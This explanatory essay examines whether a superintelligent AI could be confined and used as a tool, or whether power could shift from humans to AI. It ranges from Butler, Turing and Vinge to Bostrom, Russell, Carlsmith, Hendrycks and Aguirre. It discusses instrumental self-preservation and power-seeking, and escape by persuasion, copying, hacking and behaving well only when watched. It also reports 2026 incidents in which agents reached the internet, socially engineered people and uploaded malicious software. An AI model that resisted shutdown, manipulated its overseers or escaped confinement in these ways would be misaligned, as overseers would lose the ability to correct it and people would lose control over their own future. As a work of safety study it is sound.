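# Whether AI can be confined and used as a tool, and whether power between humans and AI could reverse

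## What confinement, tool use and power mean in this debate

AI confinement, also called boxing, means keeping an artificial intelligence in an environment that limits what it can reach and affect. Writers on the subject are mainly concerned with superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every kind of thinking. Some people think humans could confine even such an AI and use it as a tool. Others reply that humans rule other species only because humans are more capable, so a more capable AI could come to rule or confine humans. This reply is the dominance argument, which some writers call the gorilla problem or the second species argument.

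People in this debate tend not to define their terms. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to analyze guests' arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, and found that speakers left about 40 percent of their definitional premises unstated. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mostly in their forecasts and causal beliefs rather than their definitions. So agreeing on words will not end the dispute, though one podcast is a narrow sample of it. Definitions still matter because words like "tool" and "control" each have a modest meaning and an ambitious one, and an argument can shift from one to the other without anybody noticing.

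### Confinement, oracles, tools and agents

The most familiar case of confinement is a web browser. It runs a page's code in a sandbox, a computing environment that prevents the code from acting outside it, so a recipe site cannot read the tax returns on the same laptop. AI developers run their models in sandboxes for the same reason. Confinement can also involve a gatekeeper, a person who talks to the confined AI and decides what leaves confinement.

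An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. A chatbot with no web access comes close, since all it does is reply to what someone types, such as a question about a rash. A tool AI produces information or results for people to act on and does not pursue goals of its own in the world. A route planner, for example, lists possible roads but does not drive the car. An agent chooses and carries out actions over many steps to reach a goal. An agent asked to arrange a trip to Lisbon might compare flights, buy a ticket, find the hotel full and try another.

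"Oracle" and "tool AI" mean different things, though they are easy to confuse. An oracle is an AI that can only output answers. Calling a system "tool AI" includes the claim that no goals are at work inside it. An AI could have goals, choose its answers to further them, and still be an oracle.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes entities, which set goals, from systems, which entities use to reach them. A thermostat is only a system, because a person picks the temperature. A delivery driver is part of the company's system but also an entity, with his own goals about how to drive the route, and the company's parcels arrive on time only if his goals fit with the company's. Chin and colleagues would count an AI as an entity once its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed, whether or not it is conscious. A tool AI is then like the thermostat, and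 an agent may be more like the driver. The boundary is soft, and a developer can move a model across it without changing the model. For example, a chatbot that answers questions about rashes becomes an agent when someone connects it to a browser and a bank card and lets it run.

### Limiting what an AI can do, shaping what it wants

A fence keeps a dog out of the road whatever the dog would like to do. Training works on what the dog would like to do. People who want to make a powerful AI safe have the same two options, and the technical names for them are capability control and motivation selection. ("Wants" is shorthand for the goals that explain a system's behaviour, and commits nobody to a view about machine feelings.)

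Confinement means limiting what an AI can do, whatever its goals are. The developer doesn't need to know those goals, which are hard to find out because people cannot easily interpret what goes on inside a neural network. But if the goals are bad, safety depends entirely on the confinement holding. Shaping means giving the AI good goals. If it works, confinement hardly matters, but the developer has to get the goals right and know that they are right. The statistician I. J. Good favored shaping in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). Writing about machines that design better machines, he thought the important thing would be to "give them the aim of serving human beings."

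Most practical proposals combine confinement with training the model to behave well. It is still useful to ask which one a proposal mainly relies on, because a flaw in one confinement method is little evidence about whether training works, and a model's good behavior is little evidence about whether confinement would hold.

### Intelligence, capability, power and control

Much of the dispute is about what it would take for a more intelligent AI to end up in charge. Intelligence is skill at thinking. Capability is what a system can do when it has the means. Power is the means to get a wide range of things done, such as money, access, allies and technology.

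Confinement is an attempt to keep an AI's intelligence and capability while withholding power from it. Power is distinct from the other two. A structural engineer in prison is as intelligent as she was outside, and she can still design a bridge if someone brings her paper and survey data, but she has lost nearly all her power. The heir to a shipping fortune may have a great deal of power and only ordinary intelligence. The question is whether anyone can keep withholding power from a capable AI for long once its work is in use.

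Control is harder to pin down. Chin and colleagues complain, with some justice, that writers on "loss of control" seldom say what control is. On their definition, to be in control is to be able to set goals and reliably achieve them, where the goals are within plausible reach and would not come about anyway. Each condition excludes something. Nobody is in control of a lottery win, since luck is not reliable. Nobody is in control of the sunrise either, since it comes whatever anyone does. An entity that is in control must meet four requirements:

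- It can set goals, and reset them when circumstances change.
- It has a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening.
- It has enough capacity to counter whatever gets in its way, which cyberneticists call requisite variety.
- The goals of its parts fit well enough with its own.

Control in this sense means getting what one sets out to get, and control *over* something else is at most a means to that. This definition separates two losses that people often conflate. Humans can lose control of an AI system, so that they can no longer constrain what it does, and they can lose control of the things they care about, such as food supply or fair trials. Chin and colleagues observe that writers often assume the first loss leads to the second without showing how. The second can also happen alone. If people flood the courts with AI-generated fake evidence, judges may no longer be able to establish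 what happened, even though no AI has taken charge of anything. A perfectly confined AI could contribute to such a loss, because the fakes leave the confinement as ordinary output.

The definition conflicts with an existing view among some social theorists that nobody controls an economy or a political system, and that outsiders can only perturb such systems. Chin and colleagues answer that by control they mean perturbing a system skilfully, so that it reliably moves where one wants. The greater problem with the definition seems to be its breadth. It covers everything from one user's unhealthy reliance on a chatbot to the end of human government, and its proponents accept that humans have been losing control to some degree for a long time. They ask people to specify each time who has lost control and at what level. Disempowerment is the loss of control at the highest level, where humans can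 no longer shape their own future, whether this happens suddenly or gradually.

### Two senses of "reversible", and two of "confine"

A power reversal is a change after which what happens to humans depends more on AI systems than what happens to AI systems depends on humans. People who ask whether the relation between humans and AI is reversible may be asking whether such a change could happen, or whether humans could undo it once it had.

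Whether power could reverse is a separate question from whether the reversal could be undone. An army that overthrows a government has reversed a power relation, but a second uprising may restore it within a week. A species that has hunted another to extinction has done something permanent. For AI, whether a reversal could be undone probably matters more to what people should do now. If it could, developers could learn from their mistakes as engineers do elsewhere; if not, they could not recover from the first serious failure. Koçak and colleagues found disagreement on this point when they compared the views of two computer scientists, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. The two agreed on the current state of the technology and that human extinction would be unacceptable, but disagreed about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from failures. LeCun expects countermeasures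 to follow each breakthrough, while Yampolskiy expects no second chance.

"A superior species could confine humans" is also ambiguous. It may mean literal captivity, like that of a tiger in a zoo, or only that humans live within limits set by another's decisions. Deer in a forest live within such limits when people who may give them little thought decide where to build roads and how many hunting licences to issue. The philosopher Adam Bales, whose work Chin and colleagues summarise, distinguishes three ways in which AI could disempower humans. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people; in incapacitation, they undermine people's power to get what they want; and in disenfranchisement, they play the key role in deciding humanity's future. Captivity would be a case of domination. The deer's situation is closer to disenfranchisement, and it can arise without hostility or a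 plan to confine anyone. The objection that AIs would have no reason to put people in cages therefore applies only to the literal reading.

### How the question arose

In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, printed in June 1863, Samuel Butler wrote that humans are making their own successors. He said that humans are giving machines a self-regulating power that will be to machines what intellect has been to humans, and that man will eventually be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. Butler first stated these ideas in the letter and later developed them in the chapters of his novel *Erewhon* called "The Book of the Machines".

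That comparison is to domestication, not captivity, and Butler expected the machines to treat their animals well because machines need humans to build, feed and repair them. He thought each side would depend on the other until machines could reproduce by themselves. The letter, which is at least half satirical in tone, then calls for the destruction of every machine. Butler adds that if people reply that this is impossible, their servitude has already begun. Both senses of reversibility therefore appear in 1863. In Butler's account, machines are gaining power over humans without escaping from anywhere, and it may be too late to undo the change.

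The mathematician Alan Turing returned to Butler in two talks for BBC radio in 1951. In one, he supposed that humans might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but said the species should still feel humbled. The off switch has been part of the discussion ever since. In the other talk, he expected that machines would soon outstrip human powers once they started to think, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*. Commentators disagree about how much of this was a joke.

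Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, compared the owner of an intelligent machine to the owner of a slave in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). The owner wants the slave to be intelligent, so that he can help, and also obedient. But "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", and Wiener supposed that many clever Greek slaves must have steered their duller Roman masters. The slave in this example gains influence by being useful, without leaving his master's household.

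Wiener also made a separate argument about speed, which does not depend on the machine being more intelligent than its operator. People may be able to understand any machine in principle but still understand it too late. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he cannot sense his body's position. An off switch is of little use to an operator who does not know when to press it. In Wiener's example, a factory runs at maximum output until its owner, who should have stopped it six months earlier, goes bankrupt with a huge stock of bottles he cannot sell.

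In his best-known passage, written a few years later, Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." An article in Gizmodo points out that people who quote the passage often omit this condition, which makes the claim unconditional. The condition is odd because people would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, so it would have to be docile before they knew how to keep it that way.

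In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge wrote that Good had left out the disturbing part, which he thought was that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. Vinge was also replying to the engineer Eric Drexler, who accepted that superhuman intelligence was coming but argued that people could confine it physically or with rules, examine its results, and use them safely.

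Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house with only a limited data link to their masters outside, who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, the prisoners would surely devise "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. At that ratio, ten years for a prisoner are about five minutes for the masters. The example supports a weaker claim than Vinge's, because the masters still read the advice and act on it at their own pace, however long the prisoner has to prepare it. If they never act on it, it cannot lead them astray, but they also get nothing from the prisoner. The example does show that a confined AI is both useful and dangerous because people act on its advice. Wiener's example of the Greek slave raises the same problem without the confinement.

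Vinge had a different reply to rules that designers build into the machine's mind, like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than its unrestricted rivals, and that human competition would then favour the more dangerous models. His argument is about how markets and states behave and does not claim that the rules would fail, so it would apply equally to confinement that works.

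### Where the two halves meet

The dominance argument connects the question of whether people can confine an AI with the question of whether an AI could come to rule people. If greater ability brings power over others, then people confining a superintelligence must anticipate escape routes that it can find and they cannot. The ability that makes the AI useful is then also a reason to doubt that the confinement will hold. If ability does not bring power so directly, an escape may be serious but recoverable, and imperfect confinement can still be worthwhile. The matter became less hypothetical in 2026, when several of OpenAI's agents gained access to the internet during cyberattacks.

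There are four positions in this debate. Those who accept the dominance argument hold that an AI much more intelligent than humans could take over the deciding role humans now have, and could confine them in the literal or the wider sense. Defenders of confinement hold that people can build and run very capable AI within limits they set, and use what it produces without giving it power. A third group holds that power depends far more on resources, institutions and allies than on intelligence. A fourth expects people to hand over control voluntarily through a series of convenient decisions, without the AI needing to escape.

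## The case that a more intelligent AI could confine humans

Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival depends mostly on people, who decide how much forest to clear and how many park rangers to pay. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used this comparison to state the dominance argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote that humans have a modest lead over other animals in general intelligence, which gave them language, technology and complex societies. The lead compounded because each generation built on the last. If people build machines that surpass them in general intelligence, he argued, the fate of humans would depend on what the machines do.

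The computer scientist Stuart Russell named this the gorilla problem in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* defines it as the problem of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that includes substantially more intelligent machines. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, called it the second species argument, because humanity might end up as only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do most kinds of thinking at least as well as people.) Ngo thinks this could happen because humans control the world by coordinating complex societies and deploying advanced technology, and he expects AIs to become better than humans at the tasks this involves.

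Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, argues that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones. He can think of few examples besides a baby controlling its mother. Such examples are rare, but this is weaker evidence about AI than it seems, because none of the past cases involve a less intelligent party that designed the more intelligent one, as humans would with AI.

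Russell returned to the problem at a conference in November 2026, where, the Hindustan Times reported, he asked AI developers, "How do we retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves?" This wording makes the question almost impossible to answer well, because it assumes that the machines have more power than people. A defender of confinement would say that a confined AI may be far more capable than people and still have very little power. The dominance argument therefore has to justify the claim that greater capability leads to greater power, and separating its premises makes it easier to see whether it does.

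### The premises and their support

1. Humans dominate other species because of their minds and not their strength.
2. Nothing restricts that advantage to humans.
3. AI systems could have much more of it than humans do.
4. The aims of those systems could conflict with human aims.
5. The systems would then use their advantage to take over the deciding role.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) gives Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and the Bingham Canyon Mine as examples of what humans can do to their environment. He thinks abilities like planning, learning, communicating and cooperating, which he calls "intelligence" for convenience, are centrally important to explaining this power. But people use these abilities with culture and tools they have inherited, and researchers dispute how much of human power comes from that inheritance.

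The claim that nothing restricts the advantage to humans is the best supported of the five. As Carlsmith points out, a human brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, and its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second. A computer the size of a warehouse has none of these limits. Machines already surpass people at arithmetic and Go, so human ability is not a ceiling for every kind of thinking, and it would be odd if it were one for the kinds that matter here.

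Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, objects that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, humans would then not be smarter than chimpanzees, which Russell says would be little comfort to the chimpanzees. Russell's reply seems right, but it doesn't specify which dimensions matter. Carlsmith focuses on tasks that bring significant power in today's world when done at an advanced level, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. An AI could be superhuman at many other tasks without coming closer to a takeover.

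Ngo splits the fourth premise on the list into two. The first is that AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale, long-term goals. In the conclusion to *AGI safety from first principles*, he expects this because many training environments reward goal-directed behavior, and because goals that an AI learns in training will sometimes generalize to a larger scope. The second premise is that these goals will conflict with human ones by default, because human desires are complex and the existing tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate. Someone who thinks that developers can build very capable AI with no goals of its own will reject the first premise, so the question of conflict will not arise.

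The last premise is the weakest, because an AI needs both a motive and an opportunity to take over, and the earlier premises guarantee neither. An AI whose aims conflict with human aims might still do better by bargaining, or by doing its job, than by fighting. An AI with a strong motive might also lack the opportunity, which confinement is meant to deny it.

### Why a conflict of aims needs no malice

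The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker has complained that stories about AI takeover project a "parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Yann LeCun says that AIs will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell replies that self-preservation comes with almost any objective, so nobody has to build it in.

Suppose a blood service gives an AI agent the single goal of keeping hospitals stocked with blood. The agent compares plans by how much blood they would supply. It cannot stock anything after someone switches it off, so plans in which it stays on score higher. Plans that get it a bigger budget or access to patient records also score higher, because the money would pay for more donation drives and the records would help it predict demand. The agent favors these plans without fearing death or enjoying money. Staying in operation and gaining resources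 are instrumental goals, meaning they are useful for reaching some other goal, and an agent with the goal of proving theorems or selling shoes would have much the same ones.

The agent comes into conflict with people because of what they left out of its goal. If nobody told it to care about donors' health, it may pay people to give blood more often than is safe for them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks a very intelligent program could not fail in this way, because a program clever enough to subvert human society to achieve a goal would understand the problems it was causing. Russell accepts that it may understand them perfectly well. But if its goal is only about the stock of blood, understanding that donors are becoming anemic does not give it a reason to stop.

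This reply rests on what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. In Russell's example, making a self-driving car a better driver will not lead it to start refusing addresses that are divisible by 17. The thesis is about what is possible, so it does not show that bad goals are likely. But it does imply that people cannot count on a sufficiently intelligent machine to work out the right goals by itself.

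Carlsmith thinks instrumental goals make AI different from other dangerous technologies. An AI with a reason to stay in operation would work against people trying to stop it and change its methods when they changed theirs, whereas nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives two reasons why such an AI would gain power at human expense. Many types of power, such as military power, are zero-sum. Humans would also probably use their power to disable or correct the AI, which gives it a reason to take that power from them.

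The best reason to think that an AI might confine people, and not just outcompete them, is that people could be the main threat to its goal. If they are, it benefits from limiting what they can reach and affect. Keeping them out of the data centers and away from the power supply might be enough.

The argument still has a gap, because power could be useful for a wide range of goals without superintelligent agents actually pursuing it. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* follows the philosopher Dmitri Gallow in separating these two claims. More money would help nearly anybody with nearly anything, but most people don't rob banks, because they have scruples and because they would probably go to prison. An AI might have scruples too if its training went well. The risk of punishment is less reassuring, since it deters people who are weaker than the police, and the dominance argument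 concerns an AI that may not be weaker than them. So the claim that an AI will pursue power becomes more plausible as the AI becomes more capable relative to the people watching it, and it may well be false for a modestly capable AI.

Some writers think the gap could close in other ways. If power repeatedly helped an agent earn reward in training, the agent might begin to seek power for its own sake, as many influential humans do. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls this process intrinsification, and presents the premises of its case about power-seeking AI as "plausible but not certain."

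In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues from competition among AIs rather than from how any single agent reasons. Companies will run many different AIs, keep and copy the ones that do well, and drop the others, which creates the conditions for natural selection. If one company tells its AI never to break the law, and a rival tells its own AI not to get caught breaking it, the rival's AI has all the first one's options and more, so it will tend to do better and spread. Hendrycks expects this selection to favor AIs that deceive people, seek power and protect themselves, even if some developers succeed in building kinder ones.

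The mechanism is real, but how strongly it applies to AI depends on things people control, because selection favors whatever traits the environment rewards. If courts reliably fine companies whose AIs break the law, and the fines exceed the profits from breaking it, cautious AIs have the advantage. Hendrycks accepts this and proposes regulation among other countermeasures, so he is forecasting what happens when competition is intense and enforcement is weak.

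One objection grants that the AI is both misaligned and powerful. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that powerful parties with different goals often settle into relations other than conquest, so an AI might cooperate with humans or keep out of their way. Many species and states do relate to each other in these ways. But cooperation lasts only as long as each side has something the other needs or can harm the other. Humans have both kinds of leverage now, and the dominance argument is largely that they would come to have less.

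### How a lead in capability could shift the balance

Russell compares switching off a superintelligence to beating AlphaGo, the program that defeated the world's best Go players. He argues that "just switch it off" is no more of a plan than "just put the stones on the right squares", because the machine will have thought of the switch and taken steps to protect it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* likewise treats deploying power-seeking AGIs as an unacceptable risk even if nobody can identify specifically how they would gain power. A spectator can be confident that AlphaGo will win without being able to predict its moves, but a game of Go normally starts level. When players differ in skill, the weaker one can be given extra stones, and with enough of them the weaker player wins. Humans would start with nearly all the stones, since they own the money, weapons, power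 stations and factories. Whether a lead in capability could make up for that depends on what the lead would consist of.

Speed is the easiest part of the case to quantify. Carlsmith, following Bostrom, compares the few hundred times per second that a neuron can fire with the roughly two billion cycles per second of a modern computer chip, a ratio of about ten million. That doesn't mean an AI would think ten million times faster, because a single thought may take a great many cycles. But if an AI thought at even fifty times human speed, and its developers took a week to decide how to respond to something odd in the logs, the AI would have the equivalent of about a year to prepare for their decision.

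How much the machine can do in its year depends on how much of the work is thinking. It could write and test a lot of software. But if it has to find out whether a bacterium will grow, and the culture takes three days, it must wait three days, as a human would, though that is time enough for it to do five months of thinking. Speed therefore gives the largest advantage in work done inside computers, and a smaller one in work limited by physical processes.

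The ability to copy AIs may matter more. Educating ten thousand more good tax lawyers takes a country decades, but once a developer has trained one AI that is as good as a tax lawyer, it only has to pay for the computers to run ten thousand more. Hendrycks also notes that a human generation takes decades, while someone can edit an AI's code and run the new version within minutes, so millions of AI generations could fit into one human lifetime. The supply of computers limits this, however, and for now people own them and decide what runs on them.

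Copies of an AI can also coordinate in ways that people cannot. Carlsmith notes that information moves more easily between artificial systems than between brains. He also argues that because a corporation consists of people, it is limited to human abilities and guided in key ways by human values, even though it is more capable than a single person in some respects. A corporation made up of AIs would not have these limits. There is some early evidence of coordination from OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, where agents began to communicate with one another without anyone intending it, according to the Hindustan Times's account of the company's technical report.

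Research turns thinking into technology, so it is the most direct way for a mind to gain power over the physical world. The same research skills can be used to help or to harm. For instance, researchers have repurposed a drug-development AI to design toxins. An AI that is good at AI research could also improve AI itself, as I. J. Good foresaw. A lead gained this way could grow quickly, unlike the human lead over other animals, which took many generations to compound.

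Persuasion would let an AI use people's power without taking it from them. Hendrycks imagines agents that convince their overseers that an accessible off switch is a needless liability, or that take on human traits to win sympathy and eventually legal rights. Current models already try simpler versions on people. The Hindustan Times reports that in August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 actions in which models used social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access or information. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The findings show that models can use manipulation to carry out an assigned task, but not how a superintelligence would fare against a suspicious human.

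An AI that can break into computer systems can acquire other resources it needs, such as money and more computers to run copies of itself on. In one of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in 2026, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package during an evaluation, and real systems installed it. Russell thinks similar events could easily happen in financial markets. An AI could also become hard to remove even if it never broke into anything. Hendrycks suggests that the shrewdest agents would make themselves essential to power grids or banks, so that switching them off would hurt whoever did it.

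Confinement removes only some of these advantages. A confined AI cannot rob a bank or copy itself onto computers it cannot reach. But it still thinks quickly and, like the prisoners in Vinge's example, can influence people who act on its advice.

### Aguirre's "Control Inversion"

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, made the most ambitious recent version of the case in *Control Inversion* (2025), which claims that humanity is on track to build superintelligent systems that it could not control at all. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025) explains that the title refers to a reversal in which the AI comes to control its human controllers.

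Aguirre first says what he means by meaningful human control. It has five requirements, which are easier to picture for a particular system, such as an AI that runs a city's water supply:

- **Comprehensibility.** The engineers can understand what the AI is doing and why.
- **Goal modification.** They can change what it aims at, for example from low cost to saving water in a drought.
- **Behavioral boundaries.** They can set limits that it will not cross, such as a maximum dose of chlorine.
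- **Decision override.** They can reverse a particular decision, such as the closing of a valve.
- **Emergency shutdown.** They can turn the whole system off.

This list is demanding, and a system could fail it without doing any harm. It covers control over the AI, and Chin and colleagues would also ask whether the residents are getting clean water.

Aguirre then gives three arguments that nobody could meet these requirements for a superintelligence. His first is that control is inherently adversarial, because it puts humans in conflict with something faster, more strategic and more capable. He thinks humans would lose regardless of the initial constraints. This is the dominance argument applied to confinement, and it has the same weakness of assuming that the AI resists.

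His second argument does not need that assumption. Even a perfectly aligned superintelligence, wanting just what people want, would think so much faster and more deeply than they do that control over it would be impossible or meaningless. Aguirre illustrates this with a chief executive who experiences time at one fiftieth of the rate of her own company. When she sleeps for eight hours, the company gets through 400 hours, or ten ordinary working weeks. If she works 40 hours a week, she has 48 minutes for each week of the company's time. In those minutes she has to understand a week's worth of problems that her staff have mostly dealt with already. Jack Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, describes how her well-meaning staff, unable to wait for her, would find ways to work around her until the company more or less ran itself. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, finds this "quite persuasive."

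The analogy fits well for an AI that already has authority to act. It is weaker against confinement, because the staff can work around the executive only if the company's checks clear without her signature. A board that required her signature for everything would keep her in charge, but the company would then move at her pace and waste most of its speed. So the analogy seems to establish a choice between control and speed. It doesn't show that control is impossible, but maintaining control would mean continuing to give up most of that speed.

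Aguirre's third argument is about the circumstances in which people are building AI. Developers are racing each other, businesses have economic reasons to delegate more and more to AI, and AI systems may be able to spread by themselves. He thinks these pressures would undermine strong control measures even if engineers knew how to design them. Vinge similarly predicted in 1993 that competition would favor machines with looser rules.

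The first two arguments describe different ways to lose control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines active loss as an AI behaving in ways that circumvent or oppose oversight, and passive loss as its decisions becoming too complex or opaque for people to oversee effectively. Good alignment would prevent active loss but might speed up passive loss, since people have less reason to check the work of a system that has always been reliable.

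From this Aguirre draws his best-known claim, that a tool gives its user power, but AI will give less power and absorb more as it becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous. An excavator lets its driver dig a far bigger hole, and the driver still decides where to dig. A property manager who handles everything for an absent landlord also makes the landlord richer, but after ten years only the manager knows the tenants, the builders and the state of the roof. The landlord can still fire him, but doing so gets harder each year. For Aguirre, a superintelligence would be like a manager whom nobody could fire. He concludes that the race to build one defeats its own purpose, because the winner would not control it for long and the race would only determine who introduced an uncontrollable power into the world.

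The claim about absorbing power is more convincing as a description of a tendency than as a prediction about every very intelligent system. It depends mostly on the system being autonomous. The manager gains power because he acts for the landlord and accumulates knowledge and contacts, and he would not gain it just by answering the landlord's letters, even if he answered them brilliantly. Aguirre allows that a technical path to controlled superintelligence might exist in theory, through formally verified systems (systems with a mathematical proof that they behave as specified) whose developers expand their capability gradually and with extreme care. He thinks this would take a near-complete reversal of current priorities, and elsewhere he proposes that developers build tools instead of autonomous general systems.

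### How far the comparison with other species goes

Carlsmith, who takes the risk of AI takeover seriously, calls the argument from dominance "suggestive, but far from airtight." In a later essay, he describes the second species argument as the most succinct argument for AI risk, and the one he often uses when he has only two sentences, but he again says the logic is very far from airtight.

Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice, so a large lead in intelligence does not always bring dominance. Dominance may require crossing some threshold of intelligence, as humans did and chimpanzees did not, but then anyone making the argument must explain the threshold and give a reason to think there is another one above humans. Carlsmith adds that human control over other species has limits, as the difficulty of getting rid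 of rats shows. He also thinks it debatable whether intelligence, even taken to include culture and technology, best explains the control that humans do have. A single human without education or help would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

The reason he considers more important is that people will be able to control many aspects of how they build AI systems and what power they give them, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution that produced humans. Bostrom also concedes that humans have one advantage, which is that they get to build the machines.

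This difference is serious but easy to overstate. Carlsmith says that whether the control will be good enough is a further question, and he calls comparisons between evolution and machine learning "somewhat sobering." Evolution selected humans for having descendants, yet humans invented contraception. Developers select AI systems for how they behave in training, and may likewise get a system that pursues something else outside training.

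*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a simple way to express what is at stake. Let $C_{AI}(t)$ stand for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time $t$, and $C_{control}(t)$ for the combined capacity of developers, governments and others to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt them. The gap between the two is

$$G(t) = C_{AI}(t) - C_{control}(t)$$

Neither quantity has an agreed measure, so the formula cannot be used to make forecasts. It does show that faster progress in AI than in safety work does not by itself mean control is about to fail. If capability rises from 2 to 6 on some scale while control rises from 10 to 12, capability has grown twice as much, but control is still far ahead. Control can also become inadequate before AI surpasses humans at everything. Less capable systems can be hard to control if people deploy enough of them or connect them to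 important decisions. Chimpanzees had no $C_{control}$ at all, while the size of $C_{control}$ for humans is disputed.

Carlsmith thinks some of the worry remains despite these objections. Intelligent agents have already transformed the planet once, so people who create much more intelligent agency should expect dramatic effects and wonder how well they will control them. He replaced the analogy with a six-step argument about the period up to 2070. The steps are that (1) it will become feasible to build capable AI agents that plan and understand how power works; (2) people will have strong incentives to build them; (3) agents that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than agents that look attractive but sometimes do; (4) some agents will seek power in ways that cause great damage; (5) this power-seeking will grow until humanity is permanently disempowered; and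 (6) that disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

The probability of each step is conditional on the earlier ones, so the probabilities multiply. Someone who gave each of the six steps an 80 percent chance would put the conclusion at about 26 percent. Carlsmith's estimate was about 5 percent in April 2021, and he called it highly unstable. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 percent.

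## The case that an AI can be confined and used as a tool

People who think they could confine a very capable AI can accept most of the dominance argument, including that machines will surpass humans at nearly every kind of thinking and that some will have bad goals. They deny that such a machine must get an opportunity to act on its goals. Their main argument is that a prison need not be smarter than its prisoner, since a locked cell has no intelligence and still holds a chess grandmaster as securely as it holds anyone else.

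Unlike the players in Russell's comparison with AlphaGo, the developers of a confined AI design the environment in which they face it. They decide what the AI can see, what it can send out and how long it runs. They can also do things that no jailer can do to a human prisoner. If a model gives a suspicious answer, they can pause it, restore an earlier version, and ask a thousand copies of that version the same question in slightly different words. The copies cannot easily keep their stories consistent, because none remembers what the others said. Pausing also weakens the argument from speed, because a fast-thinking AI can outpace its developers only while they leave it running.

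Inspecting a model is less useful to its keeper than it seems, because the model may notice. Researchers at LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, disturbed the internal activity of several open language models while they processed a particular sentence, then asked them which sentence it had been. All the models could tell, often with perfect accuracy. The researchers discuss whether a model could use such signals to recognize that it is in training. If it could, it might behave well whenever its keeper was experimenting on it, and he would learn little even from a thousand replays.

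### Counting what the prisoner can do

The law of requisite variety, which the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby stated in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), makes the argument about cages more exact. A regulator responds to disturbances to keep some outcome where people want it. By "variety" Ashby meant the number of different possibilities. Under his law, a regulator that has fewer responses than there are disturbances is limited in what it can do.

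Suppose that, without heating, a gardener's greenhouse can end a night anywhere from zero to seven whole degrees too cold, which makes eight possible outcomes. Her heater has two settings, off and on, and adds four degrees when it is on. If she leaves it off on the four milder kinds of night and turns it on for the four colder ones, the greenhouse always ends up zero to three degrees too cold, which reduces the eight possible outcomes to four.

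No heater with two settings could do better. As long as the setting stays the same, different nights produce different temperatures. A given final temperature can therefore come from at most one kind of night with the heater off and one with it on. Each outcome accounts for at most two disturbances, so eight disturbances need at least four outcomes. In general, if $V_D$ is the number of disturbances, $V_R$ the number of responses and $V_O$ the number of outcomes, then

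$$V_O \geq \frac{V_D}{V_R}$$

provided that different disturbances lead to different outcomes whenever the response is the same. To get the right temperature every night, the gardener would need eight settings. Ashby's summary was that "only variety can destroy variety."

If the disturbances are the things a superintelligence might do, there will be far more of them than its keeper has responses. But the number of disturbances can be reduced. If the gardener insulates her greenhouse so well that a night leaves it either at the right temperature or four degrees below, her old heater is enough, because two disturbances divided by two responses is one outcome. A keeper who confines a superintelligence likewise limits what it can do instead of trying to match its every move.

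An AI that can only answer yes or no has two possible outputs per question, however much thinking it did beforehand. But twenty such answers can form more than a million different sequences, so a keeper who asks thousands of questions has restricted the AI much less than he might think.

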